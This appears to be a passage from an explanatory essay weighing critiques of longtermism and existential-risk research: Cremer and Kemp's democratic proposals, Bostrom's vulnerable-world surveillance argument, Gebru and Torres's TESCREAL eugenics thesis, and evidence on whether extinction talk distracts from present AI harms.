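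Cremer later concluded that effective altruists had left 253 comments on the paper but changed nothing that mattered (quoted in *How democratic is effective altruism really*).

### When protection becomes the danger

Cremer and Kemp borrow the idea of response risk, the harm that a remedy can do, from climate science. They think the techno-utopian approach creates a lot of this risk. Estimates of extinction risk from natural causes are at most about 0.05% per century, while Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp ask why, if most of the danger comes from technology, researchers so rarely discuss how to stop building it.

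Cremer and Kemp argue that many existential risk researchers treat technological progress as almost inevitable. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can predict far enough ahead which technologies will be dangerous, and they see no reason why such fine control should be easier than a ban. A 1976 treaty banned hostile weather modification after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and this ban seems to have curtailed further research.

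One treaty doesn't show that states would give up a technology with enormous commercial and military value. Bostrom also isn't a simple determinist. In the same 2002 paper, he imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, and that others will soon be able to use the technology to make self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere. He proposes temporary limits on the machines, close monitoring, pressure on countries that refuse to cooperate, and force if persuasion fails.

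Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's remark that a decision to go ahead with the technology "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". They leave out his qualification, "in the absence of sufficient regulation", although they mention that he is discussing technologies outside international control. Bostrom also says the force should be no greater than necessary and that compensation may be appropriate. The example is still less helpful than it looks, because he stipulates that we can predict the disaster with confidence. A government considering a real attack would probably be relying on disputed intelligence about a rival it already distrusted.

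The more famous case, surveillance, comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be several thousand such people worldwide.

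Bostrom argues that a general defense against black balls of this kind would need constant surveillance of everyone. To show what this might look like, he describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that people wear around their necks. Software would look for suspicious behavior and alert "freedom officers", who could send the police or a drone.

Cremer and Kemp are wrong to call mass surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", he leaves open whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. He gives no overall judgment on mass surveillance, and suggests that it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper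 "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Commenters defended him on the same grounds.

Cremer answered that what matters is who reads the work and how they understand it. Bostrom published it in a policy journal, and in a box headed "Policy Implications" he writes that in some scenarios worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before the dangerous technology exists. A popular version in Aeon ends by addressing readers who can influence policing or global governance. Bostrom also writes that a higher risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" in exchange for protection. This is more than a thought experiment, but Cremer and Kemp could have criticized it without presenting a conditional argument as a recommendation.

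The surveillance argument also depends much less on techno-utopian values than its critics suggest. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, so someone who cares only about people alive today could accept the whole argument.

Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will respond to talk of extinction with a "stomp reflex", using emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the threat of sudden nuclear war helped justify giving its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that governments that used more emergency provisions during natural disasters saw more deaths, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's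 size and severity. That correlation may not be causal, since governments may use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers didn't measure. The historical examples are more convincing, although the United States didn't need longtermism to justify either measure.

Bostrom had considered response risk, although Cremer and Kemp imply that he had not. In 2013 he warned that people could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk overall. But his 2019 paper has only a few sentences on how surveillance could go wrong. One commenter reasonably thought that a policy article on the subject needed to examine the history of totalitarian surveillance.

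### What Cremer and Kemp would change

Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of what could cause extinction or global catastrophe from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. Scientists could then estimate the chance of extinction without first agreeing on an ideal future. This would prevent some confusion, since journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the probability of extinction. But nobody can rank the dangers without some view of which outcomes are worst, and entrenched authoritarianism, which Cremer and Kemp themselves fear, is a catastrophe that humanity could survive.

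They also want researchers to study how exposed and vulnerable societies are, and how one failure leads to another, instead of asking whether a single hazard could kill everyone. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles may seem fairly safe by themselves, but if a war stopped the spraying for long enough, temperatures could rise very quickly. Researchers would also ask how much climate change adds to the overall danger, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Longtermists can adopt this approach without giving up any of their values. It is harder to apply to technologies that don't exist yet, about which researchers will still have to speculate.

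Cremer and Kemp care most about democracy. They want citizens' assemblies to discuss proposals for reducing existential risk, and they think ordinary citizens, who would live with the consequences, should approve such proposals before they go ahead. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of individually more capable but similar people. They also expect voters to reject extreme plans, such as sacrificing a billion people for a tiny improvement in humanity's long-term prospects.

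Commenters pointed out that future generations cannot vote, and that the paper doesn't discuss how to represent them. The public may also be cautious about the wrong things. Cremer and Kemp cite complaints that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms as evidence that the public takes risk seriously. But a public wary of new technology in general could block protective inventions along with dangerous ones.

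Another commenter doubted that different values would change the field's priorities very much. Imagine someone who wants eight billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future people only 1% of the weight of people today. If each life lasts a century, the sum is

8 billion × 1,000 centuries × 0.01 = 80 billion

Future people would still count for ten times as much as everyone now alive, so this person would also give high priority to preventing extinction. But this person might choose a moratorium on a dangerous technology, whereas a techno-utopian would develop it carefully. Cremer and Kemp want the public to choose between these options.

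## TESCREAL: the claim that these ideas descend from eugenics

Cremer and Kemp ask whether a small group's values should guide policy for everyone. Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that those values come from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by influencing who has children. Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL in public in 2023 and published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in April 2024.

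They wanted to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody agrees on exactly what AGI is, but OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gebru and Torres trace the goal to seven ideologies:

- **Transhumanism:** it is good to use technology to move beyond present human biological limits.
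- **Extropianism:** a transhumanist movement of the 1990s whose members discussed AI, copying minds into computers and settling other planets.
- **Singularitarianism:** AI will surpass human intelligence, an event called the singularity, and we should help to bring it about.
- **Cosmism:** in the modern version of the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, humans will merge with technology and fulfil most of what religions have promised.
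- **Rationalism:** here, the outlook of a community that tries to reason better, centered on LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- **Effective altruism:** we should use evidence and reason to do the most good.
- **Longtermism:** improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle because many people belong to several of these movements, and because they think all seven descend from eugenics. They also find in each the belief that technology will either give our descendants a paradise among the stars or destroy us. They don't claim that everyone in these movements believes all of this. As Globaia notes, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas.

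The paper makes a historical claim about eugenics, a sociological claim about the people and money behind AGI, and a causal claim that the ideology leads to harmful systems. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Descent from eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s, according to a research summary by Jaiswal (2025). In the United States and elsewhere, its supporters persuaded governments to sterilize people against their will. The second wave relies on genetic engineering and similar technologies, and usually leaves the decisions to parents. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave.

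The critics' best evidence is the career of the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). He was also president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the magazine Seen & Unseen. Huxley saw no conflict between transhumanism and eugenics.

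The other ideologies have a weaker connection to eugenics. Effective altruism draws heavily on Peter Singer's work on global poverty. Bostrom's premise that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs comes from the utilitarian tradition, and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended it long before him. Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics. This history is more plausible, but it complicates the charge that the ideas descend from eugenics.

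Bostrom is closer to Huxley's tradition than most longtermists are. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2002 paper on existential risks includes a short passage on "dysgenic" pressures, a word eugenicists used for anything they thought lowered a population's hereditary quality. Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and says that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seem to have fewer children. He argues that if this continued long enough, humanity might become more fertile and less intelligent.

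Bostrom gives this possibility little weight. He points out that IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century and that parents may soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence. He also thinks evolution is too slow to have much effect before other developments make the issue irrelevant. Anyone who cites the passage to show that he considers falling intelligence a major threat is therefore misreading him.

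Critics can still object that he takes the eugenicists' problem seriously enough to list it, and that genetic selection is one of his reasons not to worry about it. In *Superintelligence*, he later discussed how parents could use embryo selection to raise their children's intelligence. Torres set out the wider case against him in a January 2023 Truthdig essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres's evidence includes a 1996 email in which Bostrom used a racial slur and asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and his January 2023 apology, which Torres found inadequate.

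Even if longtermism were proven to descend from eugenics, that would not settle whether it is true. The eugenicists Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and people still use correlation coefficients despite that history. If adding up possible lives is a mistake, as Torres argued in 2021, it is a mistake regardless of who first thought of it.

Gebru and Torres have a good answer to this, because they are also making a claim about the present. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they write that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". If so, that would be a serious problem whatever the movement's origins. But quotations from prominent figures and a history of their associations can't establish how widespread an attitude is. That would require surveying the people who build these systems, or showing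 that prejudice affected particular decisions.

Transhumanists can also point out that giving parents a choice is morally very different from sterilizing people by force. Critics reply that private choices can still express the belief that intelligent or non-disabled people are worth more, and that social pressure can make a choice less free than it looks. But this disagreement is about genetic enhancement, and someone could oppose all enhancement and still think that preventing extinction matters most.

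*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the critics' ideas have an ancestry too. It says Gebru and Torres's claims about techno-utopians echo theological and ideological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century, including disputes over whether Christians could build God's kingdom on Earth. This history doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as the connection to Huxley doesn't refute Bostrom.

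### The people and money behind AGI

The sociological claim has better evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. Religion News Service reports that many of them had ties to effective altruism and that some of their early funding came from people associated with the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in 2025.

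Bostrom has been involved in much of the TESCREAL bundle. He took part in extropian discussions, helped organize the transhumanist movement, wrote about the singularity and supplied much of the argument for longtermism. His institute in Oxford also shared offices with effective altruists.

These connections show that the bundle's members influenced the companies, but not that the ideology is the main reason for the race. In 1955, decades before there were any extropians, the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed making machines that could do what human intelligence does. Companies also want profits and fear that a rival will build AGI first. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that this is a matter of opinion, and that there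 is good reason to be upset about a powerful and often racist movement. That reply addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not his complaint about omissions. A better reply would be that AGI was a fringe ambition for much of AI's history, and that people from these communities did a lot to make it a commercial goal.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, objects that the label lumps together people who disagree. Brennan's 2024 essay in the magazine Asterisk, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, contrasts Yudkowsky with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks AGI built with present knowledge would kill everyone. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists fear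 advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, or spend their money on malaria nets.

Brennan concedes that the label can be useful to outsiders. Republicans and Democrats disagree about almost everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will greatly shape the future, and that intelligent beings descended from us can and should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a creed and supposes that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the rest.

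Torres now includes effective accelerationism in TESCREAL, although it has no letter in the acronym. The movement supports rapid, unregulated AI development and began partly as a mockery of effective altruism. Torres calls the disagreement between the two movements a family dispute. In Torres's view, both want a civilization that spreads across many galaxies and differ only about when to build the superintelligence that would make it possible.

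The difference between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is larger than "only" suggests. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban AI development that Andreessen wants them to leave alone. A theory that attributes the race to build AGI to an ideology should also explain why some of that ideology's best-known believers want to end the race. But Altman's remarks about Yudkowsky give Torres a good example. Yudkowsky spent years saying how powerful and dangerous AGI could be, and some people who took its power seriously founded a company to build it.

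Brennan and Torres also disagree about what extinction is. Torres says that even in the best outcome of the race, posthumans would replace our species. Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met, and that a computer upload with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan. On Bostrom's broad definition of humanity, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without any existential catastrophe if the right successors took over. People who care about the survival of the species itself have good reason to notice this, even if they don't care about eugenics.

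James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he and Bostrom founded. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they compare the critics to conspiracy theorists who imagine that a Silicon Valley cabal is promoting one reactionary program. They say that some of the seven philosophies contradict one another, and that the left should develop its own hopes for technology instead of leaving the future to billionaires. They contested the acronym again in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

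The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, since Gebru and Torres rely largely on published writings and openly acknowledged connections, and a group of friends can share ideas and donors without plotting in secret. Hughes's career supports their point about overlap, but he is a counterexample to the political part of their account, because he has spent decades defending a democratic and egalitarian transhumanism.

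The label has since spread beyond these disputes. Andreessen's Twitter profile described him for a while as a "TESCREAList", Torres reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last essay of a 2023 Truthdig series on eugenics. Torres now calls the bundle a secular religion that offers immortality, a paradise in the literal heavens and, for people who have their bodies frozen, resurrection. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) repeats the comparison in a scholarly discussion of religion, and the Catholic writer Eric Sammons repeats it in *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (2026), for Crisis Magazine. Brennan answers that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world and that there is nothing sinister about it.

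### Does the ideology produce harmful systems?

Gebru and Torres think people who expect AGI to bring utopia will want one system that can do almost anything. Such a system needs so much data, computing power and money that only a few companies can build it, which concentrates power. It also has no defined purpose, so nobody can list the conditions under which it must work or test it properly. Companies can then talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" while avoiding responsibility for the people their products already harm.

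The harms are real, but some of the clearest examples came from narrow-purpose systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which accepts much of the eugenics genealogy, cites face-analysis software that made more errors for some combinations of race and gender, and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Developers could build either system without believing in a posthuman paradise. Discrimination in a general-purpose model could likewise come from biased data or careless testing, so the harm by itself is poor evidence about the builders' ideology.

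Gebru and Torres propose that developers build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. The health algorithm shows that this would not prevent discrimination, but it might make discrimination easier to detect. Researchers knew what the algorithm was supposed to do, so they could show that it was failing Black patients. Developers can test a general-purpose model on particular tasks too, but they can't anticipate everything people will use it for. People who fear extinction also have reason to like the proposal, since a system built for one task, such as translation, is unlikely to take over the world. Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky on whether to build AGI than the idea of a single bundle would suggest.

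Gebru still doubts the motives of those who warn about extinction. In an interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she says the billionaires' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he didn't consider climate change the existential risk, and says he answered that climate change would not kill every single human but AI could. That answer is close to Bostrom's distinction, and Musk may well have believed it. Gebru's explanation fits executives who describe AI as deadly while asking for money to build it, but not people who want nobody to build it. She develops her views on technology and ideology in a memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, due in February 2027.

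### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports, without endorsing it, some critics' argument that elites worry about extinction because AI's other dangers will reach everyone else first. Prominent people have ranked extinction above those other dangers. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct the other issues "cease to even matter".

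The public doesn't seem to think like this. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

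Critics can reply that their main worry was always legislators with limited time, funders with limited money, and companies that can choose which dangers to measure, rather than newspaper readers. An experiment with headlines can't show how any of these groups would have acted if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Silva looks at researchers instead, using language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

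These figures are better evidence of a division of labor than of neglect. The models had to put each paper into a single field, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics, so this method guarantees some of the difference. The figures also don't show that the growth of safety research took money or researchers away from ethics.

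Silva has more direct evidence in the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. These list the dangerous capabilities that should trigger extra precautions. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for racial discrimination, however severe. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company might deal with discrimination under another policy, but the frameworks are where it commits to act when a model becomes too dangerous.
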